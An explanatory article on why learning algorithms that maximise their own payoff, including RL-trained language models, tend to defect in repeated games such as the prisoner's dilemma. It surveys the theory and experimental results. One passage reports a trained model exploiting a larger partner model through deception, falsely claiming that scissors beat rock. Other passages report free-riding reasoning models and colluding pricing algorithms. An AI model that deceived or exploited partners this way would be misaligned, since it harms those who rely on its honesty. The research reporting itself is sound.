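# Why payoff-maximising learning algorithms can fail to cooperate with people in repeated games

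## Repeated games and what a payoff-maximising learner tries to do

In a repeated game, the same players play a single game, called the stage game, many times, and each can react to what happened before. Game theorists use repeated games to model lasting relationships, such as two firms that set prices every week, or a person and a software agent that divide up work every day. Interests in these relationships usually conflict only in part, so the games that describe them are general-sum, which means that both players can gain or both can lose. Economists and computer scientists have written many algorithms that learn to play such games from experience, and most of these algorithms aim to increase the payoff of the player that runs them.

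How well this works depends heavily on the game. The methods machines most commonly use rely on gradient ascent, which changes a strategy in small steps in whatever direction raises the payoff fastest, or on related optimisation techniques. These methods have produced strong play in checkers, chess, poker and Go, which are all zero-sum games, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. In social dilemmas, each player's pursuit of its own payoff can leave everyone worse off. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (Whiting, Gautam and colleagues, 2020) describes the typical result of these methods in such games as "myopic, non-cooperative, and low performing". The paper gives two reasons. The players adapt to each other, so each one learns in a changing environment (non-stationarity), and repeated games have many equilibria, which are pairs of strategies from which neither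 player gains by changing alone.

Whiting and colleagues were summarising a pattern already known from earlier work. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, noted that reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) had done well in zero-sum games and in games where all players share one payoff, but less well in general-sum games. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, still list non-stationarity and the choice among equilibria as the two main difficulties.

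### One round of the prisoner's dilemma, and many

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard small example. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the partner 2, while defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. If each player also receives a base payment of 1 per round, which keeps the numbers from going negative, one player's payoffs are these:

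| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Player defects | 3 | 1 |

Defecting pays 3 rather than 2 if the partner cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the partner defects. Because defecting pays 1 more either way, it is the dominant move, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. Both players then get 1, when they could each have got 2 by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs.

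Repetition changes the problem because a move can now affect what the partner does later. How much that matters depends on the discount factor γ, which is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. γ can represent either patience or the probability of another round, and the mathematics is nearly the same. If both players can foresee the last round, both will defect in it, which leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Experimenters studying repeated play with people therefore tend to hide the length of the game. Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014), in *Learning in Repeated Games*, ran each game for 50 to 57 rounds without telling participants how many to expect.

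Three strategies for the repeated dilemma come up often. Always-defect defects in every round. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects in every round after that.

Suppose both players use grim trigger. Each receives 2 in every round, and the discounted total is

2 + 2γ + 2γ² + … = 2 / (1 − γ).

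A player who defects now gets 3 at once. From then on the partner defects, the best reply is to defect as well, and every later round pays 1:

3 + γ + γ² + … = 3 + γ / (1 − γ).

Continuing to cooperate is at least as good as defecting when 2 / (1 − γ) ≥ 3 + γ / (1 − γ). Multiplying through by (1 − γ) gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2γ, or γ ≥ 1/2. The same comparison applies to defecting in any later round, so grim trigger against itself is an equilibrium whenever γ is at least 1/2. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) uses a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold to show how abrupt the change can be. Defection in every round is the only equilibrium when γ is below 1/2, and many others appear when it reaches 1/2.

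Tit-for-tat has the same threshold in the running example. Against a tit-for-tat partner, each act of cooperation lowers the learner's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 2 in the next round, which is worth 2γ now. Cooperating therefore raises its total discounted payoff if 2γ exceeds 1, that is, if γ exceeds 1/2.

Both players always defecting is an equilibrium at any value of γ, since neither gains by cooperating alone with a partner who never responds. Patience therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. People seem to respond to the threshold. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of laboratory experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, found that cooperation is more likely where an equilibrium can support it.

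The folk theorem generalises the point. If the players can jointly reach a pair of average payoffs, and each would get more than the other could hold them down to, then some equilibrium of the repeated game produces that pair when both are patient enough. In the proof, the players follow an agreed pattern, and each threatens to punish any departure by the other as harshly as possible from then on. In the running example, a player who always defects can hold the other down to 1, so any reachable pair in which both get more than 1 qualifies. Some of these pairs are unequal. Suppose one player cooperates in every round while the other defects in every third round, and any departure sets off permanent defection. The first player averages 4/3 and the second 7/3, and at γ = 0.9 neither can do better by breaking the pattern. The theorem shows which payoffs can be stable but, as Wolfe and Plotkin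 (2026) remark in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, not which equilibrium learners will reach.

Even in a single round of Chicken, the players disagree about equilibria, because each prefers the one in which the other yields. In the version that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues used, both players get 0.84 if they both yield and nothing if they both hold firm. If only one yields, the one who yields gets 0.33 and the other gets 1. If the game is repeated, the players can also use threats to sustain an outcome in which both yield.

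### The objective depends on the partner

The usual objective of a learning algorithm is its expected discounted payoff. If π is the algorithm's own strategy, σ the partner's, and r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the algorithm's payoffs in successive rounds, the objective is

J(π, σ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where E stands for the average over whatever chance the two strategies involve. The partner's payoff appears nowhere in it. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) makes this point about policy-gradient methods, the form of gradient ascent common in reinforcement learning: even the modern versions optimise only each agent's own return. Cooperation can still serve such an objective, as the derivation above shows, so a learner that ends in mutual defection with a partner who would have reciprocated has failed by its own standard.

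However, the algorithm controls only one of J's two arguments. The table gives the total discounted payoff for two simple strategies at γ = 0.9 in the running example.

| | Partner always defects | Partner plays tit-for-tat or grim trigger | Partner always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 10 | 12 | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 20 | 20 |

Neither row is higher against every partner, and no other strategy would be best against all of them. Unconditional defection is the best reply to a partner who always defects and to one who always cooperates, but against grim trigger, any strategy that keeps the partner cooperating earns much more than unconditional defection does. The instruction "maximise J" is therefore incomplete until σ is specified.

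Computer tournaments support this. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat scored highest in the first tournament and won again in the second, against a field of 63 entries whose authors had all seen the first results. Some twenty years later, other researchers ran a tournament with nearly the same rules but different entrants, and tit-for-tat came fourteenth out of fifty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

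The difficulty mostly does not arise in zero-sum games. In a two-player zero-sum game, each side has a strategy that guarantees it a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does, and it cannot expect more than that against a competent opponent. A learner can aim for this payoff without knowing whom it will face. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting also guarantees a minimum payoff, but that payoff is only 1, and a learner that settles for it gives up the whole gain from cooperation.

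If the partner's strategy σ is fixed, even a complicated one that reacts to the past, the learner faces a single-player problem with a best solution. If the partner is also learning, σ changes over time, partly in response to the learner's own moves. Shoham and colleagues concluded that designers should first specify a class of opponents, then judge a strategy by the reward it earns against that class. Many algorithms take a simpler approach. Weis and colleagues describe the standard independent learner as one that maximises its own expected return while treating the other agents as part of the environment. Such an algorithm is a naive learner, meaning that it improves its payoff as though the partner's strategy were fixed.

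### Three meanings of "myopic"

Critics often call these algorithms myopic. The word covers at least three different properties, which call for different remedies.

One reason a payoff-maximising learner may defect is heavy discounting. With a discount factor of γ = 0.3, the 2 that a tit-for-tat partner returns in the next round is worth only 0.6 today, less than the 1 the learner gives up by cooperating. A learner that defects in this case is correctly pursuing an objective that gives the future little weight. If γ were above 0.5, cooperating would be the better choice.

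Other learners nominally value future payoffs but lack the memory to detect a move's delayed effects. Suppose an algorithm stores only the average payoff from the rounds in which it made each move, and tries both moves at random against tit-for-tat. The partner copies the algorithm's previous move, so it is equally likely to cooperate or defect whatever the algorithm does now. Cooperation earns 2 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 1, while defection earns 3 or 1, an average of 2. Defection therefore looks better by one point, even though each cooperative move adds 2 to the algorithm's payoff in the next round, because the algorithm credits that gain to whichever move it makes next. Fictitious play also misses delayed effects. It counts the partner's past moves and chooses the best single-round reply to those frequencies, which in a prisoner's dilemma is always defection. Ishowo-Oloko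 and colleagues judged it too myopic to learn profitable compromises in many games. Against tit-for-tat, an algorithm could learn the benefit of cooperation if it remembered just one round and credited later payoffs to earlier moves.

Patience and memory of the last round would not be enough against a partner who is slowly changing strategy, because a learner can have both and still ignore its own effect on what the partner learns. Shoham and colleagues write that "one cannot separate learning from teaching", and illustrate this with a small game in which a row player chooses Up or Down and a column player chooses Left or Right. Down earns the row player 2 instead of 1 if the column player chooses Left, and 4 instead of 3 if the column player chooses Right. But a column player who keeps seeing Down will learn to answer with Left, and the row player ends up with 2. If the row player keeps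 choosing Up, the column player learns that Right pays better, and the row player ends up with 3. The column player also gains, getting 2 instead of 1. A naive learner playing as the row player compares Up and Down against the column player's current behaviour, finds Down better every time, and never discovers that repeatedly choosing Up would have led the column player to choose Right.

Raising the discount factor γ does not help a learner that lacks the memory to trace a delayed payoff to the move that produced it. A longer memory of moves may not help a learner whose update rule takes the partner's strategy as given. Both learners can miss payoffs that count towards their own objectives.

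### Measuring cooperation in other games

In the prisoner's dilemma one of the two moves is plainly the cooperative one. Elsewhere it is much less clear what should count, and researchers who compare algorithms across many games need a definition that applies to all of them. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, use the Nash bargaining solution. For each player, take the maximin value, the highest payoff that the player can guarantee whatever the partner does. The solution is the outcome that maximises the product

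(u₁ − v₁)(u₂ − v₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the players' payoffs and v₁ and v₂ their maximin values. The product is large only if both players gain a good deal over what they could have secured alone.

In the running example, both maximin values are 1, so mutual cooperation gives a product of (2 − 1)(2 − 1) = 1. If the players took turns exploiting each other, each would average 1.5 and the product would fall to 0.25. The lopsided pattern with a defection in every third round gives 4/9. In Chicken, with the payoffs above, yielding guarantees a player 0.33, and the Nash bargaining solution is for both to yield. The solution can vary from round to round. In a game where two players pick from a shared set of blocks, Crandall and colleagues identify it as taking turns at the most valuable set.

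Crandall and colleagues measure cooperation by the share of rounds in which a pair plays the bargaining solution. In one of their user studies, this share correlated strongly with payoffs (r = 0.909), though they treat mutual cooperation as something that supports high payoffs, not as a substitute for them. Their measure excludes fair but less lucrative divisions, even though two people who settle on one have cooperated in the ordinary sense. Whiting and colleagues, whose experiments with a block-sharing game called the Block Dilemma produced many such settlements, count them as cooperation and report the more lucrative kind separately.

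## How gradient ascent on one's own payoff learns to defect

For a naive learner that uses gradient ascent, treating the partner as fixed comes down to a short formula. Let θ stand for the numbers that determine the learner's strategy, such as its probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round, and let φ stand for the partner's corresponding numbers. The learner's expected discounted payoff J depends on both. At each update the learner replaces θ with

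θ + δ ∇J(θ, φ).

The gradient ∇J is a list of slopes, one for each number in θ. Each slope measures how fast J rises or falls as its number increases while every other number, including all of φ, stays the same. The step size δ is a small positive constant that sets how far the learner moves. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) defines the naive learner by this rule. In the paper's experiments, both players apply the rule at the same time, each to its own payoff.

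J already includes the partner's reactions during a game, such as tit-for-tat cooperating in the round after the learner cooperates. The formula leaves out only the learner's effect on the partner's later updates of φ. So a naive learner with enough patience and memory can discover that cooperation increases its payoff, but only if the partner's present strategy already rewards cooperation.

### How responsive the partner has to be

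Suppose the partner in the running example reacts only to the learner's last move, cooperating with probability p if the learner just cooperated and q if the learner just defected. The partner's responsiveness is p − q.

As against tit-for-tat, one act of cooperation costs the learner 1 now. But it raises the probability that the partner cooperates in the next round only by p − q, so the expected return is 2γ(p − q) instead of 2γ. The partner's reaction to that one act ends there, because a round later it is reacting to the learner's next move. Over the whole game, the learner's payoff is

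J = K + [2γ(p − q) − 1] × A,

where A is the expected number of times the learner cooperates, with later rounds discounted as usual, and K collects the terms that the learner cannot influence. This holds for every strategy the learner might use, however long its memory. A small gradient step therefore makes the learner more cooperative if the bracket is positive and less cooperative if it is negative. The bracket is positive only if

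p − q > 1/(2γ),

which is about 0.52 at γ = 0.96. The table gives the value of the bracket for several partners at that discount factor.

| Partner | p | q | p − q | Net gain from one act of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Reciprocates weakly | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.42 |
| Plays tit-for-tat but forgives 30% of defections | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.34 |
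| Plays tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.92 |

The weak reciprocator rewards cooperation, but the reward is smaller than the payoff the naive learner gives up by cooperating. The learner therefore earns more by defecting against this partner, as long as the partner never changes.

At the start of training, the gradient almost always points towards defection, because learning algorithms usually start from random strategies and few of these are responsive enough to exceed the threshold. If p and q are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the average responsiveness is 0, and the share of partners above the threshold is (1 − 0.52)²/2, or about 11%. With more patience, this share rises only to 12.5% as γ approaches 1. When two such learners meet, each needs the other to be responsive enough, and the chance that both are is a little over 1%. A newly initialised neural network is typically an even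 worse partner, because its probability of cooperating is nearly the same whatever happened in the previous round.

A partner may also respond to its own last move, so one act of cooperation can have effects that last several rounds. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, worked out the own-payoff gradient for this wider class. Each strategy has four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round. The game is the same type of prisoner's dilemma as the running example, and future rounds are not discounted. They study evolving populations, but the same mathematics describes a naive learner whose partner is a copy of itself. With the cost of cooperating at only a tenth of the benefit, they calculated the gradient at 6,561 evenly spaced strategies. It lowered all four probabilities at 3,269 of them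 (about half) and raised all four at 1,424 (22%). In the running example the cost is half the benefit, which is much less favourable to cooperation.

LaPorte and colleagues also prove that, away from the edges of the strategy space, the gradient is zero only at strategies that give a partner the same payoff whatever the partner does. The threshold above is a special case. In the running example without discounting, if a partner's responsiveness is exactly 1/2, a player who cooperates gets back the same payoff it gave up.

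### Why reciprocity does not form by itself

If responsive partners are what naive learners need, one might hope that training would produce them. The slopes show why it generally does not. Suppose the learner cooperates with probability x after the partner has cooperated and with probability y after the partner has defected, so that tit-for-tat corresponds to x = 1 and y = 0. Suppose also that the partner is unresponsive and cooperates with probability s in every round. The learner then cooperates in a fraction sx + (1 − s)y of rounds, and its average payoff is

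1 + 2s − sx − (1 − s)y.

The slope is −s for x and −(1 − s) for y. Raising either probability reduces the learner's payoff, so gradient ascent lowers both. A learner that answered cooperation with cooperation would give its partner a reason to become more cooperative, but the learner would benefit only through the partner's later updates, which the naive formula leaves out.

A responsive partner does not make the learner reciprocal either. Once the partner's responsiveness exceeds the threshold, both slopes turn positive, and the learner moves towards cooperating after defection as well as after cooperation. This is profitable against a fixed tit-for-tat partner, but the gradient never assigns value to responsiveness itself.

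Some responsiveness can still appear as a by-product, because x and y fall at different speeds. When the partner cooperates less than half the time, y falls faster than x, so the gap between them widens. Suppose two learners start with x = y = 0.5, react only to each other's last move and adjust their probabilities in small equal steps. If they maximise their long-run average payoff, (1 − x)² + y² stays at 0.5 as they learn, so x has fallen to about 0.29 when y reaches 0. By then neither player cooperates at all, and their responsiveness has risen from 0 to only 0.29, short of the 0.5 at which cooperating would start to raise a player's payoff.

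These two learners would still cooperate 29% of the time after their partner cooperated, but neither now cooperates. The slope for x is proportional to s, the partner's rate of cooperation, so the response to cooperation is trained less as cooperation becomes rarer. If the partner cooperates in one round in a hundred, the slope for y is 99 times as steep as the slope for x.

Two features of practical algorithms weaken the signal further. First, most programs adjust a number w and convert it into a probability with an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), which is nearly flat at both ends. A small change in w moves the probability about 25 times less at 0.01 than at 0.5. Second, a learner that estimates its gradient from actual play has to try cooperating before it can observe the consequences. If both players cooperate independently in 1% of rounds, they cooperate together in about one round in 10,000.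 If a learner in this state were then paired with a tit-for-tat partner, it would be slow to discover that it should cooperate.

### Experiments with small learners

Researchers had seen reinforcement learners settle into defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma since the 1990s. Foerster and colleagues tested whether gradient methods did the same. These methods were the baseline for LOLA, their rule that anticipates the partner's learning. Their payoffs were those of the running example minus 3, so mutual cooperation gave −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Each strategy consisted of five probabilities, one for the first round and one for each outcome of the previous round, enough to represent tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always-defect. They set γ at 0.96 because cooperation is known to need a long horizon.

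In 50 training runs with exact gradients, calculated from the formula for J with no sampling error, the naive learners learned to defect after every outcome. They averaged −1.98 per round, or 1.02 on the scale of the running example, with a standard deviation of 0.14. One run that reached mutual cooperation and 49 that reached mutual defection would produce this average and spread. When the learners estimated their gradients from play, the average was again −1.98, with a standard deviation of 0.00 to two decimals. Sampling error therefore cannot explain the failure, since the learners with exact gradients did no better.

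The same paper reports a test in the Coin Game, which Lerer and Peysakhovich devised as a richer version of the dilemma. A red player and a blue player move around a small grid on which one coin, either red or blue, appears at a time. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose 2. Leaving the partner's coin alone therefore gives up 1 point and saves the partner 2, the same loss and gain as cooperating in the running example. If both players grab every coin they can reach, each averages 0 points.

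The Coin Game is harder to learn because cooperating means steering towards some coins and away from others over several steps, rather than choosing a single labelled move. The players in this experiment were neural networks with memory that worked from an image-like map of the grid. Over 10 training runs, the naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour, which amounts to defection.

In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) let learning rules compete, with long-run payoffs deciding which rules spread. They found that learning that pursues only one's own payoff is unstable in most of the classical two-player repeated games. Other rules displace it even though the competition is decided by the payoffs it is meant to maximise.

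### Language models that start out cooperative

A language model has learned from a great deal of human text, and developers have then trained it to be helpful, so its starting strategy is not random and may well include some tendency to cooperate and reciprocate. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether this tendency keeps the model from learning to defect when it is trained to maximise its own payoff.

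They trained open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families using GRPO, a policy-gradient method. In GRPO, models play a group of games from the same starting conditions, and a move becomes more likely if the payoff that followed it beat the average of the other games in the group. In the multi-agent version, each player is a naive learner because it applies this method only to its own payoff. The models trained through self-play in ten-round games.

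One of the three games was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt called the moves A and B and never named the game, so that the models could not just recall text about it from their training data. In Split No-Comm, another of the games, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls in each round. To each player, every item of a given kind is worth either 1 or 10. Both players know all the values, and each states how many items it wants to keep. If their demands exceed the supply, they share the items in proportion to those demands. Both do best over time if each item goes to whoever values it more.

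The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and conversation. Each player receives a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, while the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both state their demands. If they tell the truth and the winner takes all the coins, each averages 50 points a round.

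Training led to greedy play in every game and every model family. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models began with payoffs above the level of mutual defection and then drifted down to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before they fell into it, while the Llama and Gemma models started poorly and went straight to greedy play. In Split No-Comm, the trained models demanded all of every item, even items they valued less than their partner did. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands honestly but still demanded all the coins.

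Piche and colleagues also trained a model with a learning-aware method, Advantage Alignment, and then repeated the training without the one term that accounts for the partner. Removing that term leaves naive GRPO, except that the model does some of its training against older versions of itself. The last column of the table gives the average payoff per round over three runs without the term.

| Game | Both greedy | Both fully cooperative | Naive training |
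|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Split No-Comm | 82.5 | 127.5 | 83.5 |
| Trust-and-Split | 27.5 | 50 | 29.0 |

Another comparison makes it unlikely that the models failed for a reason other than their objective. Piche and colleagues kept the algorithm and the game but rewarded each player with the sum of both payoffs. In Trust-and-Split, the models then reached 49.9 points out of a possible 50, so they were able to find the cooperative solution. But rewarding the total produced cooperation without reciprocity, which left the models open to exploitation. When paired with greedy models, they earned 17.5 points and the greedy models earned 50.6.

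The fixed length of ten rounds doesn't seem to explain the defection, though it is a more serious worry because players who can foresee the last round have a reason to defect throughout. Piche and colleagues found no difference when they made the length random, and most runs of Advantage Alignment learned to cooperate in the same ten-round games.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, obtained the same result with a different algorithm. They trained pairs of Gemma 2 models, small Google language models with 2 billion parameters, using PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players ended with an average payoff of 1.00, the payoff for mutual defection, with negligible variation across five runs.

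A similar failure occurred in the stag hunt, where hunting stag together gives the highest payoff, hunting stag alone gives the lowest, and hunting hare is safe. Cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator even in a single round of this game, yet nine runs in ten ended with both players hunting hare. A naive learner's gradient favours stag only if the partner already hunts it often enough.

### Training against a fixed partner

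The threshold implies that ordinary gradient ascent should learn to cooperate if the partner is responsive and does not change, and this is easy to check.

Piche and colleagues ran this test in Trust-and-Split. They froze models that Advantage Alignment had taught to reciprocate, then trained new models against them with naive GRPO. Averaged over eight runs, the new models learned to cooperate, because greedy play no longer raised their payoffs. When the frozen partner was instead GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI set to reason only briefly, the smaller model began to exploit it after about 50 training steps, and the gap in payoffs kept widening. It did this partly through deception. It would assert that scissors beat rock, claim on that basis to value the coins more, and ask its partner to demand less, and GPT-OSS-120B went along with it. In a single run against GPT-5 nano,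 a small commercial model, the same training also led to exploitation, after about 150 steps.

An experiment in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) seems to contradict the prediction. It used PPO to train the same small Gemma model against a fixed tit-for-tat partner, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, so cooperating with tit-for-tat earns more than defecting for any discount factor above 1/3. The model nevertheless learned to defect. Always defecting is a best reply to tit-for-tat only for a player who gives the future little weight, although the paper describes the outcome as a classic equilibrium against that partner.

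The training software probably explains the discrepancy. Tennant and colleagues used a standard library with a default version of PPO. Garcia Segura and colleagues point out that this version suits only problems in which each answer earns its whole reward at once. If Tennant and colleagues kept that default, the update never credited a move with the partner's reply to it, and the effective discount factor was 0. The model would then have been myopic, and its defection would be weak evidence about learners that count later rounds. Garcia Segura and colleagues wrote their own multi-round version of PPO, so their result does not have this problem.

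### An exception with varied partners

Weis and colleagues showed that ordinary gradient learners can also learn to cooperate with each other in a prisoner's dilemma with each payoff 1 lower than in the running example. The learners were neural networks with memory of all earlier rounds in a 100-round game. Each played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed partner whose five probabilities of cooperating were random. The learners received no information about which kind of partner they had.

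One of the study's two algorithms was a naive learner that used a standard policy-gradient method. It learned to cooperate with other learners when trained with this mixture of learners and fixed partners. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed partners, the learners learned to defect against each other, as in the earlier experiments. They also did so when the researchers identified each learner's partner to it at the start of each game.

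The second comparison suggests that training against the mixture makes a player responsive within a single game, because it must work out its partner's strategy from the partner's moves and let its own play depend on them. The other learner's gradient can lead to cooperation only if its partner is responsive in this way. The result is consistent with the account above, in which reciprocity fails to form between learners that meet only each other, but it shows that gradient ascent on one's own payoff need not end in defection. It comes from small networks in one game, and nobody has yet shown that the same recipe works for language models. Weis and colleagues expect it to, since those models already adapt to the content of their prompts.

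### Reasoning models without training on the game

Most language models that play repeated dilemmas in experiments have not been trained on them. They choose each move from the rules and history in the prompt, and their weights do not change, so their play is only indirect evidence about gradient ascent. It is still somewhat relevant, because developers use reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before answering, and several groups have asked whether these models pursue their own payoff more narrowly.

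Two studies from 2025 suggest that reasoning models cooperate less than conventional language models in public goods games. In these games, each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everyone, so each gains by letting the others pay. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compared two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, over repeated rounds. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, and also made GPT-4o less cooperative. Groups with more o1 players earned less in total. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found the same contrast in a version where players could join an institution that punishes free-riders. Conventional models hardly ever free-rode, while reasoning models did so much more often and earned less.

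Results vary more in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *SODE* (2026) reports that reasoning models may abandon cooperation for short-term gains, while conventional models often fail to retaliate, which invites exploitation. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that Qwen3 and Phi4 kept cooperating only when they met the same partner repeatedly and their group was also competing with other groups. *CoopEval* (2026) found that in social dilemmas with no added mechanism to support cooperation, every recent model in the study defected throughout, whether reasoning or conventional, large or small. Most of the models' stated reasons appealed to their own payoff.

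The most favourable result comes from *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025), which entered language models in a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma against 240 classical strategies. The models did not defect first, retaliated against defection, and were willing to forgive. They scored about as well as the best classical strategies and sometimes better, and they adjusted within a few rounds when an opponent switched strategy mid-game. A language model can evidently reciprocate without being trained on the game's payoffs. The models that Piche and colleagues trained also started above the level of mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, but they lost that advantage as they learned to maximise their own payoffs.

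## Best-response learners, Q-learning and regret minimisation

Three families of learning rule other than gradient ascent can also end in mutual defection, though for different reasons. Fictitious play predicts the partner's next move and makes the best reply to it. Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each move, and regret minimisation shifts towards whichever move would have earned more in the past. However, pairs of Q-learners sometimes learn to cooperate.

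### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, which Yan and Cercone (2010), in *Thoughts on Multiagent Learning*, credit to a 1951 paper by Brown, counts the partner's past moves and makes the best single-round reply to their frequencies. If the partner has cooperated in a fraction f of the rounds so far, the algorithm expects these payoffs in the running example:

- cooperating: 2f
- defecting: 3f + (1 − f) = 1 + 2f

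Defecting looks better by exactly 1 whatever f is, so no history of play can lead the algorithm to cooperate. Against tit-for-tat it collects 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round. Its count then correctly shows a partner who nearly always defects, but not that the partner is responding to the algorithm's own defections. Describing tit-for-tat takes at least two numbers, one for how often it cooperates after cooperation and one for how often it cooperates after defection, and fictitious play stores only the overall rate.

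A learner can avoid this limitation by counting the partner's moves separately for each possible outcome of the previous round. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also tested a model-based learner that does this, then works out the strategy with the highest long-run payoff against a partner who behaves that way. This learner can represent tit-for-tat exactly. Yet two copies of it settled into mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma in under 100 rounds, as did two fictitious-play learners. The copies probably defect because their early moves depend little on the previous round. Each therefore models its partner as barely responding to what it does, and the best reply to such a partner is to defect.

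### Q-learning against a fixed partner

Q-learning keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for every move a in every situation s. The number estimates the total discounted payoff from making that move now and playing as well as possible afterwards. After each round, the algorithm updates the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ].

Here r is the payoff received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the moves a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest experience gets. The algorithm usually makes the move with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it explores by picking a move at random.

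The result depends on what the table treats as a situation. A learner with no memory has only one situation, so its table has only two entries, one for each move. The term γ max Q is then the same for both moves, and only the immediate payoff can make their values differ. Defection therefore looks better against tit-for-tat, for the same reason as with an algorithm that stores only average payoffs. The learner may go back to cooperating once tit-for-tat has retaliated for a while, but it cannot settle on cooperation.

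A learner that conditions on the last joint move does better, because its table can credit a move with the partner's reply. Cooperating with tit-for-tat costs 1 now and returns 2 a round later, so once the estimates are correct,

Q(s, cooperate) − Q(s, defect) = 2γ − 1

in every situation. The learner cooperates if γ exceeds 1/2, the same threshold as before. At γ = 0.9, cooperating with a partner who is about to cooperate is worth 20 in total and defecting is worth 19.2.

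Tit-for-tat never changes its strategy, so learning to play against it is the kind of single-player problem for which Watkins designed Q-learning in 1989. With suitable exploration, the algorithm converges to the best strategy. If two Q-learners defect against each other, the cause is that they are learning at the same time, since each can learn to cooperate when its partner's strategy is fixed.

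In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) found that all their Q-learners learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, but all had difficulty against another learner. They blamed the changing environment that each learner created for the other, and the fact that neither started with a policy designed to encourage cooperation. Learners did best when they used a longer history of past rounds, stored their values in lookup tables instead of recurrent neural networks, and explored for longer.

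Crandall and Goodrich (2010) later argued that most of the leading algorithms of the time failed to make profitable compromises for the same reason, which was that their partners were learning too. To address this, Crandall and Goodrich proposed M-Qubed, a reinforcement learner that balances best responses against caution and optimism.

### Pricing algorithms that learn to collude

Economists have since found Q-learners that cooperate in pricing, where cooperation is unwelcome. Two rival sellers both profit if they keep their prices high, but each can gain for a while by undercutting the other. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated pairs of sellers that chose among 15 prices in every round. Each seller was a Q-learner that remembered both prices from the previous round, so its table covered 225 situations and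 had 3,375 entries. The discount factor was 0.95. The sellers began by choosing prices at random and gradually stopped exploring.

Calvano and colleagues let each pair play until neither strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. With mid-range settings for learning and exploration, this took 850,000 rounds on average. Across the range of settings, the pairs ended up earning 70% to 90% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made over the one-round equilibrium. They kept prices high by punishing price cuts. When one seller cut its price, the other temporarily cut its own, and then both gradually raised their prices back.

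Memory and patience had roughly the effects that theory predicts. Sellers with no memory, which cannot punish, priced close to the competitive level. Lowering the discount factor to 0.35 reduced the gain to 16%, and the coarse list of available prices could account for most of that remaining gain.

Bad learners can also arrive at high prices, so high prices alone are weak evidence of collusion. In an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, sellers restricted their output most when they had no memory and no concern for the future, conditions under which collusion could not have been worthwhile. Calvano and colleagues therefore computed the best reply to each seller's final strategy. In about half of the 1,000 pairs in their main setting, each seller's strategy was a best reply to the other's. On average, a seller lost only 0.2% by not playing optimally.

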